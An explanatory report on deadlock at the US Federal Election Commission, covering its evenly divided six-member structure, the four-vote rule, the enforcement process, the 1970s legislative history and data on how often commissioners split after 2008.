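# Deadlock at the Evenly Divided Federal Election Commission

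## How does the Federal Election Commission make a decision?

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the United States agency that regulates money in elections for the House, the Senate and the presidency. Congress created it in 1974 to administer the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), following the Watergate scandal and controversial fundraising in the presidential campaigns of the 1960s. The FEC publishes the financial reports that candidates and political committees file, writes regulations, answers questions about what the law allows, administers public funding for presidential candidates who take it, and brings civil cases against violators. Six commissioners head the agency, and nearly every significant action requires four of their votes.

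FECA gives the FEC exclusive authority over civil enforcement, which mostly means negotiated penalties and occasionally a lawsuit. The FEC has no say over how states register voters or count ballots. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. A person who knowingly and willfully breaks the contribution or spending rules, in amounts of $25,000 or more in a year, can go to prison for up to five years. The commissioners may refer such a case to the Attorney General, but prosecutors do not depend on them. Garrett (2025) notes in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress, that criminal enforcement continues even when the FEC has too few members to act.

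### Six seats, at most three to a party

Under section 30106 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Federal Election Commission*, the President appoints six voting members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The section also lists the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House as nonvoting members, but a federal appeals court held in 1993 that their presence violated the separation of powers, and they no longer serve.

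The statute limits each party to three seats but reserves none for Democrats or Republicans, so a President could in principle fill three seats with independents. In practice, Garrett writes, the two parties have divided the seats equally, with the partial exception of Steven Walther, a commissioner until 2022 who called himself an independent but often voted with the Democrats. Congressional leaders reportedly suggest many of the nominees. Congress chose an even number of seats to insulate the agency from political pressure, and the three-seat limit means that any four commissioners must include at least one from outside the largest party bloc.

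Commissioners serve a single six-year term, and two terms expire every other year. A commissioner whose term has expired may stay, with full powers, until a successor takes office. Since the President does not have to nominate anyone on schedule, some members have stayed for years past their terms while other seats have been vacant.

Each year the commissioners elect a chair and a vice chair from different parties, and no one may serve as chair more than once in a term. The job is mostly procedural. The chair calls meetings to order, checks that enough members are present, introduces the business and rules on points of order, though three commissioners can overturn those rulings on appeal. The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, and unlike the chairs of many boards cannot cast an extra vote to break a tie.

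### What takes four votes

Under Section 30106, the commission ordinarily decides by a majority of its members, but some acts need four affirmative votes. These include issuing or changing a regulation, conducting an investigation, reporting an apparent violation to law enforcement, and starting or appealing a civil suit. Defending the agency in court when a complainant sues over a dismissal or a delay also takes four votes, so three commissioners can prevent the FEC from defending its own decision.

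The FEC also needs four votes to issue an advisory opinion, its formal answer to someone who asks whether planned conduct is legal. Anyone who relies on the opinion in good faith is safe from penalties under FECA. If only three commissioners vote for an opinion, the FEC does not issue one, and the person who asked does not get that protection.

The commission's internal rules are known as Directive 10. Under the version in the Federal Register's *Rules of Procedure* (2008), any motion that exercises a power under FECA, including one to decide a case, needs four votes. A procedural motion needs only a majority of at least three. Procedural motions include those to adjourn, postpone a matter to a later meeting, or ask the staff for a status report or further study.

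The four-vote requirement stays the same when seats are empty. To block an action, three commissioners must withhold their votes when six are in office, two when there are five, and one when there are four. Directive 10 also forbids proxy voting, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

At the start of December 2026, the FEC had only two commissioners left, both Democrats. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee had just sent two Republican nominees to the full chamber. If the Senate confirms both, the FEC will be able to act again, but only when all four commissioners agree.

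The effect of a vote count depends on the kind of motion. The table compares a motion to find "reason to believe" (the finding that lets the FEC open an investigation) with a motion to postpone the same case.

| Vote (for–against) | Motion to find reason to believe | Motion to postpone |
|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | Passes | Passes |
| 4–2 | Passes, with votes from more than one party or from an independent | Passes |
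| 3–3 | Fails | Fails |
| 3–2 | Fails, although most of those voting were in favor | Passes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, and so are the terms used to describe them. A tie is a vote with equal numbers on each side, usually 3–3 or 2–2. A deadlock occurs when no position gets the four votes it needs, whether or not the vote was a tie; FEC documents often call this a split vote. The commission lacks a quorum when fewer than four commissioners are in office or present, and it then cannot hold a valid vote on its main work.

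### The path of a complaint

Anyone who believes that a person or group has broken the law can file a complaint. It must be in writing, signed, notarized and sworn under penalty of perjury, and FECA bars the commission from acting solely on an anonymous complaint. Cases also begin when agency staff find problems in an audit or a filed report, and a few begin when people report their own violations. According to the FEC's guide to the process, people who do so can generally expect their penalty to be reduced by 25 to 75 percent.

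The complaint goes first to the General Counsel, the FEC's chief lawyer. Staff in that office check that it describes a violation within the agency's jurisdiction and give it a number as a matter under review, or MUR, the FEC's term for an enforcement case. Within five days they send a copy to the respondent, the person or group accused, who then has 15 days to explain in writing why the FEC should take no action. Until the case closes, the law requires the commission to keep its own actions confidential, but the complainant may publicize the complaint, and campaigns routinely do.

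Next the staff rank the case under a priority system that the commissioners have approved. They recommend dismissing complaints that do not merit further resources and assign the more serious ones to attorneys. The General Counsel then sends the commissioners a report on each assigned case, recommending that they either find reason to believe or dismiss.

The commissioners discuss the report in a closed session. The General Counsel has no vote, and the commissioners may reject the advice, but those who block a recommendation to proceed must explain why in writing, and a court can review their explanation. Outsiders probably find it hard to judge how open the discussion is. *Policy Statement Concerning Enforcement Procedures* (Trainor, Dickerson and Lindenbaum, 2025) describes commissioners who often arrive unsure of their vote and willing to listen. Its three authors were commissioners at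 the time and had an interest in presenting the sessions well, but they came from both parties (two Republicans and a Democrat).

The commissioners then vote on whether to find "reason to believe", the first vote that three of them can use to stop the case. The FEC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Commission Action in Matters at the Initial Stage* (2024) sets a modest threshold for this finding. The evidence must be enough to warrant an investigation, and the alleged violation must be serious enough to pursue, either by investigating or by going straight to settlement talks. The finding does not establish that anyone broke the law. The alternative is dismissal, which may be because the evidence does not support the charge or because the violation is real but too small to justify the expense or be a priority. Before 2024 the commissioners had at least seven ways to dispose of a case at this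 point, which the FEC itself said had "fostered confusion".

If the vote is 3–3, the motion fails (Moore, 2025), but that doesn't dismiss the case. Under Directive 10, a motion to dismiss should also need four votes, because closing a case is an exercise of the commission's powers, so the same split can defeat that motion too. Usually the commissioners then agree to close the file, and the case ends without a majority having said whether the conduct was legal.

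The commissioners take this vote before anyone has subpoenaed a document or questioned a witness. They have only the complaint, the reply, the public record and the staff's analysis. If three of them find that insufficient, the FEC will not gather any more evidence.

If four commissioners instead vote yes, the General Counsel's staff may investigate, but they must first give the commissioners a plan setting out the scope of the inquiry. The commission has renewed that requirement, known as Directive 74, until June 30, 2027, according to an FEC notice. Because the statute requires four votes to conduct an investigation, three commissioners can presumably stall the case a second time by withholding approval of the plan. Once the investigation begins, the FEC can demand sworn answers, documents and testimony, audit the respondent's books, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas.

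Many cases can settle at this stage, before anyone has reached a firmer conclusion about guilt. These early talks generally last no more than 60 days. Any agreement needs four votes, so three commissioners can block it if they think the terms are too harsh or too lenient.

If there is no early settlement, the General Counsel writes a brief on the facts and the law. The respondent has 15 days to answer it and may ask to argue the case in person. The commissioners then vote on whether there is probable cause to believe that a violation occurred. This is a stricter standard than the one they applied at the start, and they now have evidence to consider. Proceeding again takes four votes, so three commissioners can end the matter.

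A probable-cause finding does not itself produce a penalty. Section 30109 of the U.S. Code, *Enforcement*, requires the FEC to first spend 30 to 90 days trying to settle, though the minimum drops to 15 days if the finding comes within the 45 days before an election. The penalty in an ordinary settlement cannot exceed $5,000 or the amount involved in the violation, whichever is greater. For a knowing and willful violation, the usual limit is $10,000 or twice the amount involved. Three commissioners can also refuse a settlement. A signed agreement bars the FEC from further action in the case as long as the respondent keeps to it.

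If talks fail, the FEC can force the respondent to pay only by suing in federal district court and winning, and filing the suit requires another four votes. Referring a knowing and willful violation to the Attorney General also requires four votes. A complainant who objects to a dismissal, or to the FEC's failure to act within 120 days, can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* (2015) describes these votes as points at which substantive action stops unless four commissioners agree. This sequence gives opponents of enforcement an advantage. To take a disputed case to court, supporters must get four votes to find reason to believe, again to find probable cause, and again to file suit, possibly over several years and with different commissioners. Opponents can block the case with three votes at any one of these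 stages. Delay can also help them, because a five-year statute of limitations applies to these cases.

### Late reports and minor cases

The FEC handles late and missing financial reports through a separate process, the Administrative Fine Program, in which it may impose a fine without first trying to negotiate one. A published schedule sets the fine based on factors such as the amount of money involved and the respondent's earlier violations. The respondent receives written notice, can contest the finding, and has 30 days to ask a federal district court to review it.

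A second track, the Alternative Dispute Resolution Program, takes fairly simple cases of various kinds and tries to negotiate a quick settlement. According to the Congressional Research Service, cases on both tracks are typically simpler and less controversial than full MURs. Deadlock is presumably rare in these cases. Republicans and Democrats seldom disagree about whether a report arrived on time, and a fixed schedule leaves little room to argue about the size of the fine. The commissioners tend to split over what the law covers, and those disputes are handled as MURs.

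## Why did Congress give each party half the seats?

Congress settled on an even split in 1974, after three years of argument over whether campaign finance should have an independent regulator. Legislators paid little attention to the number of seats. They added the four-vote rule in 1976, when a Supreme Court decision forced them to rewrite the law. The House committee that drafted the rule defended it as a guard against partisan enforcement. Documents from the period support only part of the account critics of the FEC often give, that the committee's chairman, Wayne Hays of Ohio, wanted an agency that would tie.

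### From no commission to six seats

Under the 1971 version of FECA, two congressional officers, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, oversaw congressional campaigns. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing agency, oversaw presidential ones. Hays, a Democrat, championed this system and strongly opposed an independent agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other members doubted that congressional employees would enforce the law against their own employers.

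Premack, in *FEC takes shape under Hays’ watchful eyes*, drew on more than 3,000 pages of archives and found only one day on which legislators discussed whether the number of seats should be odd or even: August 3, 1971. Senator James Pearson, a Kansas Republican, had earlier suggested five members appointed by the President. Senator John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat, preferred six, because equal representation "removes that suspicion" of unfair treatment. Pastore was not worried about indecision, since he expected commissioners of good caliber to report abuses anyway. Pearson granted that most commissions need an odd number to reach decisions, but would accept six here to "accentuate the bipartisan nature" of the body. He cared most about its independence from Congress. The Senate still passed a bill with five seats, and the House then refused to have any commission.

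After Watergate, that refusal was no longer tenable. In February 1974, a Senate committee proposed seven voting members. The Senate would choose two, the House two and the President three. Only the congressional choices had to be balanced between the parties, so one party could have held five of the seven seats. Hays's committee countered with a four-member "Board of Supervisory Officers". The presiding officers of the two chambers would have chosen its members, two from each party, and congressional committees would have had the final say on its rulings.

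Bill Frenzel, a Minnesota Republican who led the House campaign for an independent commission, complained that the fox was now "living in the hen house and managing the farm". He and Dante Fascell, a Florida Democrat, proposed six commissioners instead, and Congress adopted that number.

Congress's *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1974* (1974) had the President pro tempore of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the President each appoint two members, who could not belong to the same party. Both chambers had to confirm all six. By law, the majority and minority leaders of each chamber recommended its two appointees, so party leaders helped choose the regulators. The commission decided by a majority vote of its members, which meant four votes when all six voting seats were full. Three commissioners could therefore block action two years before Congress wrote the four-vote requirement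 into law.

The Congressional Research Service quotes the historian Robert Mutch, who describes the appointment process as Congress's "grudging acquiescence" to a form of independence for the commission. In his account, Congress kept as much control as it could.

### *Buckley* and the four-vote rule

The Supreme Court took away much of that control on January 30, 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*. It upheld FECA's contribution limits, disclosure rules and public financing, and struck down some of its limits on campaign spending. It also held that the FEC could not exercise its full enforcement powers, because congressional leaders had appointed four of the six commissioners. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President appoints the officers who enforce federal law, with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser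 officers. The Court delayed this part of its ruling for 50 days to give Congress time to respond. Congress missed the deadline, and from March 23 the sitting commissioners had only the powers that *Buckley* left them.

President Ford asked for a simple bill to reestablish the commission, and nearly 100 House members sponsored bills of that kind. Hays's committee instead produced a 58-page revision of the election laws without holding a public hearing, and approved it 15–9. The bill had the president appoint all six voting members and required four votes to start an investigation, go to court or take similarly important steps.

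The Committee on House Administration explained the rule in *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), its report on the bill. The committee wrote that elections were too sensitive a subject for a system that left "room for partisan misuse", but that the enforcers also needed independence. It offered the four-vote requirement to address both concerns. Congress had "no continuing voice" in enforcement actions, and the committee said the rule would ensure that they came from "a mature and considered judgment". It also grouped the rule with sworn complaints and compulsory settlement talks as ways to weed out weak cases before they reached court.

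The phrase about Congress's "continuing voice" is revealing because the committee gave Congress considerable influence elsewhere in the bill. Either chamber could already veto the FEC's regulations. The bill extended that power to advisory opinions by requiring the FEC to turn them into regulations. Congress could not veto an investigation or a lawsuit, so the committee relied on a high voting threshold for those. The committee did not discuss what would happen if the commissioners split 3–3 when it explained the threshold.

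House and Senate negotiators settled the final text in the U.S. House of Representatives' conference report of the same title (1976). The text limited each party to three seats and extended the four-vote rule to regulations and advisory opinions. The first commissioners' terms would expire in pairs, with each pair held by members of different parties.

The new threshold changed little when all six seats were filled, since a majority of six is four. It mattered when seats were empty, because three of five commissioners were a majority but could no longer open an investigation. The House adopted the conference report 291–81 on May 3, 1976, and the Senate followed 62–29 the next day, according to the roll-call archive Voteview.

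| Plan | Voting seats | Who would choose the members | Most seats one party could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee draft, 1974 | 7 | Senate (2), House (2), President (3) | 5 |
| Hays's committee, 1974 | 4 | Senate (2), House (2) | 2 |
| Law of 1974 | 6 | Senate (2), House (2), President (2) | 3 |
| Law of 1976 | 6 | President, with the Senate's consent | 3 |

### Did Wayne Hays want an agency that would tie?

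Meredith McGehee, then head of the watchdog group Issue One, told Attkisson in *Dysfunction at the FEC*, a television report from the 2020 campaign, that Hays had said, "I'm going to make it three and three so it has to tie." She gave no source for the quotation. Jack Murphy, the FEC's first General Counsel, made a similar charge in a 2015 interview that Premack reports. Murphy said that since Hays could not stop the commission, he could "emasculate it by giving it this bipartisan identity". Karl Sandstrom, a Democratic commissioner from 1998 to 2002, thought Hays was only "somewhat" responsible.

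These accounts came about forty years after the events. Murphy's deserves the most weight because he worked at the agency while Hays's committee oversaw it, but he had no direct view of the bargaining in 1974. Earlier testimony about Hays's hostility appears in Regulation's *Reflections on the Election Commission* (1979), where a former commissioner recalled a "running battle" with him. Asked whether Congress had tried to protect itself, the former commissioner said yes, "especially through the legislative veto", but that complaint was about congressional control, not tied votes.

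The history of the number six does not fit McGehee's version well. Pastore argued for six members in the Senate in 1971, when Hays wanted no commission at all. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader whom McGehee credits with the idea of five members, also favored six that day. In 1974, Frenzel and Fascell proposed the six-member amendment to make the commission more independent than Hays's board. Hays did propose an even-numbered board himself, which could have tied 2–2. Premack concludes that the archives support Murphy's account, on the theory that reformers accepted a flawed commission rather than get none. Pearson's 1971 remarks are consistent with that theory but do not show that Hays demanded the concession.

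The strongest evidence against the story is that none of the dissenters on Hays's committee objected to the four-vote rule or the even split in 1976. They were looking for sabotage and had every incentive to point it out. Seven Republicans signed minority views accusing the majority of turning the FEC into "a virtual sub-committee" of their own panel. Frenzel added a list of seven ways the bill removed the commission's independence. He objected to vetoes over advisory opinions, parts of regulations and even forms, and to a clause that would have let either chamber abolish the FEC by resolution.

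A committee report's silence does not show what Hays privately hoped for. Premack acknowledges that members may have agreed on the number behind closed doors, and most of them have died. There is ample evidence that Hays wanted a weak commission under congressional control, but the record contains no statement by him that he chose an even number to produce ties. The Supreme Court ruled his preferred tool, the legislative veto, unconstitutional in 1983, but the four-vote rule survived.

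### The case for an agency that sometimes cannot act

The even split has a serious defense, whatever Hays intended. Most federal regulatory commissions have five members, up to three from one party, and their majorities tend to follow the President's agenda. Darryl Wold, who served on the FEC with Sandstrom, told Premack that Congress deliberately avoided this arrangement for an agency that regulates federal elections. He also believed the even split had given the FEC's decisions credibility.

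The argument for an even split is that partisan enforcement would do more harm than deadlock. If three commissioners from the President's party could act alone, they could investigate rival campaigns, subpoena their records and dismiss complaints against their own side. An investigation takes up a campaign's money and attention even if the FEC finds nothing, and by then the election may be over. A party that used enforcement to win elections could also keep the power to do so again. A deadlock may let a real violation go unpunished, but it leaves both campaigns free to compete, and the Justice Department can still prosecute the worst offenses. If the danger of partisan enforcement is real, it makes sense to accept a fair number of missed violations to avoid it.

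Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, and David Keating make this case in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*. They quote Senator Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, who warned during the original debates that the FEC could become "a tool for harassment by future imperial Presidents". Cranston concluded that the President should have no power over the commission. *Buckley* made that impossible. Once the President appointed every member, the party limit and the four-vote rule had to provide most of the protection Cranston wanted.

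Smith and Keating also say that some reformers changed their minds. Trevor Potter, a former commissioner, and Adav Noti, who together lead the Campaign Legal Center, had both urged Congress to give the FEC an odd number of members. In 2025, after the commission lost its quorum, they argued for leaving it without one because President Trump might use a functioning FEC as a "partisan weapon". Smith and Keating say this proves that the reformers' own proposal was dangerous. They are persuasive on that point, because an odd-numbered commission would have given the President's party a majority.

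A President with a cooperative Senate could find a fourth vote on the existing commission by appointing a sympathetic independent alongside three members of his own party. The commission is therefore less reassuring than they imply when they ask where Trump would have found that vote.

Ten Republican former commissioners defended the even split in a November 2026 letter to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes them as saying that the structure prevents either party from "exercising biased control", but only when there is "a bipartisan quorum". The timing was partisan, since Democrats had just won the Senate and the former commissioners wanted two Republicans confirmed before January. But the commission they asked for would have two Republicans and two Democrats, so neither party could act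 alone.

Lee Goodman, a Republican who chaired the FEC in 2014, made a similar distinction in his interview with Attkisson. He called the even split a "prudential feature" and blamed the lack of a quorum on politicians who had failed to fill the seats.

### Regulators chosen by the regulated

Critics answer that this defense addresses only one kind of abuse. An even split makes it hard for one party to attack the other, but it does nothing to stop both from going easy on themselves. Commissioners who owe their seats to party leaders may not want rules that would inconvenience both parties, and voters, challengers and minor parties have no commissioners of their own to object. If all six commissioners agree to leave a common practice alone, there is no deadlock to draw attention to it.

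The 1974 law explicitly gave party leaders a role in appointments, and the role survived as a custom after the 1976 law dropped it. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, the Senate Democratic leader traditionally recommends a nominee for a Democratic seat when a Republican is President. NOTUS's *Trump Nominates Two Republicans to FEC, Paving Path to End Monthslong ‘Shutdown’* reports that congressional leaders recommended three people for the seats that fell vacant in early 2025, including Jonathan Peterson, a Democrat from Elias Law Group, which represents Democratic campaigns. According to the Hill piece, lawyers who advise political clients often become excellent commissioners because they know the field. Their experience also gives them years of loyalty to one side.

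The parties seem to have been comfortable with the system from the start. In his statement on the 1974 bill, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, President Ford said that both national party committees had expressed pleasure with it. McGehee told Attkisson that the FEC was doing what its creators intended, "which is not much of anything". In a November 2026 statement, *Congress must ensure FEC nominees are committed to impartiality*, the Washington watchdog group CREW blamed "partisan entrenchment" for leaving the commission largely ineffective.

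It is harder to show that commissioners actually collude. Deadlocks on enforcement motions are evidence against a general truce, because each one means that some commissioners wanted to proceed. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner from 2013 to 2017, described her Republican colleagues to Attkisson as an immovable bloc, and Goodman accused her of partisan voting, so the two do not seem to have been colluding. The commission also imposes penalties in some large cases. Attkisson cites a $775,000 settlement with a group that had supported John Kerry in 2004, and $940,000 in fines over foreign donations to a super PAC (an independent fundraising group) that backed Jeb Bush, though both penalties came long after the candidates had received any benefit from the money. The critics have a stronger argument about incentives, because party leaders help choose the commissioners, and politicians who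 benefit from weak enforcement have little reason to change the system.

Yet the custom that critics dislike also provides much of the protection that defenders credit to the statute. A three-seat limit protects Democrats only if the people in the other seats are willing to resist a Republican President, and opposition leaders have the strongest reason to find such people. In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and passed over Peterson. In *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, from Senator Alex Padilla's office, Senate Democrats accused him of ignoring a "longstanding precedent" of bipartisan slates. Greenwood reported that the committee sent the pair to the full Senate on a party-line vote. FECA did not require the President to nominate a Democrat alongside them or to take the Democratic leader's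 advice about whom to choose.

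## How often do the commissioners deadlock, and why?

Before 2008 the commissioners rarely deadlocked. From 2003 to 2007, about one enforcement vote in a hundred ended without four votes for any position. In 2019 about one in three did. Deadlocks clearly became more common, but how common depends on what one counts, and commissioners on both sides have publicized the counts that suited them. The cause of the rise is less clear, but most of the evidence points to a dispute over how far the law should restrict political money, which grew much sharper after three new Republicans joined the commission in the summer of 2008. There is less evidence that commissioners deadlock to shield their own parties.

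### What counts as a deadlock

The FEC does not regularly publish figures on deadlocks, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2015. FEC staff compiled its most detailed figures after the Committee on House Administration asked for them in 2023. Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, sent the figures to the committee in *Supplemental Responses* and objected to how the committee had framed the question.

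The staff started with the 451 MURs that the commissioners had discussed in closed session after April 1, 2019, and had closed by May 1, 2023. The staff called a vote split if neither side won at least four votes. In 289 of the cases, or 64 percent, at least one vote split. In 64 cases, or 14 percent, every vote split except the one to close the file.

Those 451 cases exclude another 168 easy ones that the commissioners settled without meeting, each with a single written ballot and often unanimously. A case generally reaches a closed meeting only if somebody disagrees with the proposed outcome. Including the 168 brings the total to 619 and lowers both percentages.

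| | Cases discussed in closed session (451) | With written-ballot cases added (619) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one split vote | 289 (64%) | 289 (46.7%) |
| Every vote split, apart from closing the file | 64 (14%) | 64 (10.3%) |

The three Republicans objected that even the lower figure for "at least one split vote" exaggerates the conflict. Commissioners often propose a motion they know will fail, to record their first preference or see who supports it, before everyone agrees on something else. If the commissioners split 3–3 over a large penalty and then agree 6–0 on a smaller one, the case is still counted among the 289. The Republicans are right that this count is a poor measure of how often the commission fails to reach a decision.

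The count of 64 has the opposite fault, because it leaves out any case in which at least one vote succeeded. Suppose the commissioners split 3–3 on whether a group illegally hid its donors, then agree 6–0 that it left a required disclaimer off an advertisement. The main allegation goes no further, but the case is not among the 64. The Democratic commissioner Ravel (2017) complained of much the same pattern in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*. She wrote that commissioners would deadlock on the full investigation the General Counsel had recommended, and those who wanted it would then accept a narrower one because they could get nothing else.

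The most useful number would be how often the General Counsel recommended enforcement and three commissioners blocked it, but none of the four percentages isolates that. It is at most 46.7 percent for this period, since every such case contains a split vote, and it is probably much lower.

The committee had asked about every vote that lacked four in favor, which would make a 2–4 defeat a deadlock. The staff separately reported motions that four or more commissioners had voted against, since at least four had agreed. Including those motions would add 24 cases and raise the 64 percent to 69. The staff's approach seems right, because commissioners can reject a motion and still resolve the case. In a case about the campaign committee Pingree for Congress, a motion to dismiss lost 1–5, and the commissioners then held several unanimous votes that led to a settlement with a substantial penalty.

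### The rise after 2008

In *The Devil We Know?*, the most thorough study of the earlier years, the political scientist Michael Franz coded the votes in 747 completed enforcement cases, most of them about the elections of 1996 to 2004. When six commissioners were in office, they held 1,342 votes, of which 739 were 6–0 and only 32, or 2.4 percent, were 3–3 ties. Only 19 of the ties set all the Democrats against all the Republicans; in the other 13, each party had at least one dissenter. At least one vote failed for lack of a majority in 38 of the cases, or about 5 percent. Franz concluded that the FEC "almost never deadlocks".

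That was out of date by the time a journal published his study in 2009. The Congressional Research Service, in *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, examined the first year of the commissioners who took office in mid-2008. The FEC closed 183 MURs between July 2008 and June 2009, and 24 of them (13.1 percent) had deadlocked. The count includes only votes that stopped the commission from agreeing on how to proceed. Seventeen were ties, and the other seven were 3–2 or 2–3 votes in which a commissioner was absent or recused. In all 24, Democrats voted one way and Republicans the other.

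The commissioners deadlocked slightly more often on advisory opinions, in 5 of 29 requests (17.2 percent), though in three of those they still answered part of the question. They did not deadlock on any of the 224 minor cases in the administrative fine and dispute resolution programs, or on the four regulations they voted on. The regulation votes are weak evidence that they agreed, because commissioners who know that a proposed rule has only three supporters can postpone the vote.

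Ravel's report extends the record to 2016. Her staff reviewed the votes in every MUR closed from 2006 on, excluding votes to close the file. The share of these votes that deadlocked rose from 2.9 percent in cases closed in 2006 to 30 percent in those closed in 2016. Over the same period, the share of cases with at least one deadlocked vote rose from 4.2 to 37.5 percent, and the share that ended because of a deadlock rose from zero to 12.5 percent. The last figure is close to the 10 to 14 percent of cases in 2019–2023 in which every vote split, although the definitions differ.

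Most of the increase in Ravel's figures came in a single year. The deadlocked share of votes averaged 9.6 percent for cases closed through 2012, then jumped to 26.2 percent for those closed in 2013. But Ravel grouped votes by the year each case closed, and the commissioners may have voted much earlier. Some cases that closed in 2006 had opened in the 1990s.

Ravel also cites the Congressional Research Service, which found deadlocks in 24.4 percent of the MURs closed in 2014, as evidence that the rate had nearly doubled from 13.1 percent in 2008–2009. Some of that increase must come from a change in definition. For 2014 the Congressional Research Service counted any case that included a vote without a majority of four, a broader test than the one it had used in 2009.

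The longest series of annual split-vote figures comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger enforcement. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester, covers every year from 2003 to 2019. The table below combines their annual figures. Each vote is counted separately, so a single case or request can appear several times.

| Years | Split votes on enforcement | Split votes on advisory opinions |
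|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 39 of 3,634 (1.1%) | 27 of 209 (12.9%) |
| 2008–2012 | 123 of 866 (14.2%) | 58 of 188 (30.9%) |
| 2013–2016 | 204 of 962 (21.2%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| 2017–2019 | 299 of 992 (30.1%) | 10 of 45 (22.2%) |

The early enforcement percentages are probably too low, because Holman and Winchester's early totals presumably include many routine votes unlikely to be contested. They list 1,036 enforcement votes for 2003 alone, while Franz found fewer than 1,500 in roughly a decade of MURs. But the larger early totals cannot fully explain the rise in the percentages, because the number of split votes also grew, from 5 in 2006 to 132 in 2019. Those 132 occurred in eight months, since the commission lost its quorum at the start of September 2019.

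Commissioners split on about one in eight advisory opinion votes even in the quiet years, which makes sense, since people seldom ask for an official opinion when the answer is obvious. The worst year was 2012, when they split on 27 of 52 votes. Audits look more like enforcement. The commissioners split on 7 of 363 audit votes from 2003 to 2008, and on 47 of 157 from 2009 to 2019.

The Republican commissioners gave a more favorable count in September 2016, telling NBC News that 86 percent of that year's 394 votes had reflected bipartisan agreement and 78 percent had been unanimous. Ravel went through the list and found that it included 20 approvals of minutes, dozens of personnel decisions and more than 50 routine matters from the late-report program, and agreement on such votes doesn't show how the commissioners handle serious complaints.

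In Holman and Winchester's figures, at least 10 percent of enforcement votes split in every year from 2008 to 2019. Smith and Keating, in their Washington Examiner article, put deadlocks at "typically less than 5%" of substantive votes, with rare rises to 20 or 30 percent. Their estimate is fair for the years Franz studied and may hold for the agency's fifty-year history as a whole, but it does not describe the recent commission.

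### Did deadlocks decline after 2019?

Figures that FEC staff compiled for Congress suggest that deadlocks may have peaked in 2019. Of the 85 closed cases that the commissioners discussed between April and December of that year, 72 (85 percent) had at least one split vote. The share fell to 69 percent in 2021 (137 of 200 cases), 58 percent in 2022 (101 of 173) and 50 percent in the first four months of 2023 (11 of 22). The share of cases in which every vote split fell from 24 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2021, 13 percent in 2022 and 5 percent in early 2023. The figures for 2020 cover only 11 cases because the commission had a quorum for about six weeks that year.

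Some of this decline may be an illusion, because the staff could count only cases that had closed by May 2023. Disputed cases tend to take longer, and sometimes the commissioners could not agree to close one, so the counts for later years probably leave out some of the worst deadlocks.

No comparable count of deadlocks covers the two years from May 2023 to the loss of the quorum on April 30, 2025. The FEC closed 134 MURs in fiscal year 2024, including 26 with settlements, and 148 in fiscal year 2025, including 25 with settlements. Its enforcement statistics do not separate deadlocks from cases that the commissioners agreed to dismiss, so the low number of settlements does not show how often they deadlocked.

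A news report excerpted in AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) also described a change in voting. It said the commission had "suddenly come unstuck" because one Democrat was joining the three Republicans to loosen limits on raising and spending money. That Democrat was probably Dara Lindenbaum, who chaired the FEC in 2023. Franz (2025) placed the commissioners on a scale by how similarly they voted and described Lindenbaum as "pretty moderate in historical terms". On that scale, the Republican Trey Trainor and the Democrat Shana Broussard were more polarized, and Ellen Weintraub was further left than any other Democrat.

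However, four votes to loosen the rules do not guarantee four votes for enforcement. *The Landscape of Campaign Finance in the Digital Age*, Loney's student summary of work with Franz, still found that commissioners tended to side with their own party. It drew mainly on the previous four years of votes. Deadlocks over what the law should permit may have eased while deadlocks over whom to investigate continued.

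### Why deadlocks became common

Critics usually blame the even split. Democrats called for changes to the commission's makeup at a House hearing in September 2023, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). The even split makes a 3–3 vote possible, but something else must have changed, because the commission had the same six seats and four-vote rule in 2003, when it recorded nine split votes on enforcement.

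Polarization is the broadest explanation. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) examined federal agencies where the law limits how many members can come from one party. Its results suggest that Presidents who must fill seats from the other party have become less likely to pick its mildest members. As party and ideology have grown closer together, these appointees have come to share the views of their own party more than those of the President who appointed them. The law scholar Dan Tokaji, in an abstract on Election Law Blog, also treats the FEC's party-line deadlocks as part of a wider polarization.

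The votes show some of this happening before 2008. Franz found that, after allowing for differences between cases, a typical motion received about half a vote less in 2006 than in 1996. That change was too small to cause many ties when most motions passed 6–0. In *Partisan Trends in the Federal Election Commission*, Foley, who worked with Franz, extended the record to cover 1990 to 2021. Recent commissioners voted with their own party more consistently than earlier ones, and Republicans much more so than Democrats. In Foley's chart, which appears to leave out unanimous votes, 3–3 is the most common result.

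Polarization does not fully explain the deadlocks, because it grew gradually while they rose suddenly. Holman and Winchester list 2 split enforcement votes in 2007 and 42 in 2009. In between, the commission went six months without a quorum and then got an entirely new set of Republicans. On June 24, 2008, the Senate confirmed the Republicans Caroline Hunter, Donald McGahn and Matthew Petersen, along with a new Democrat, Cynthia Bauerly, and Steven Walther, who had served before. They joined Weintraub, who stayed on.

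Ravel quotes McGahn as saying that he would "plead guilty as charged" to not enforcing the law as Congress had passed it, but that he meant to enforce it as the courts had upheld it. His critics saw this as sabotage. In press coverage collected by Accountable.US (2020), a liberal watchdog group, one critic argued that three commissioners who opposed campaign finance law could "undermine the law from within".

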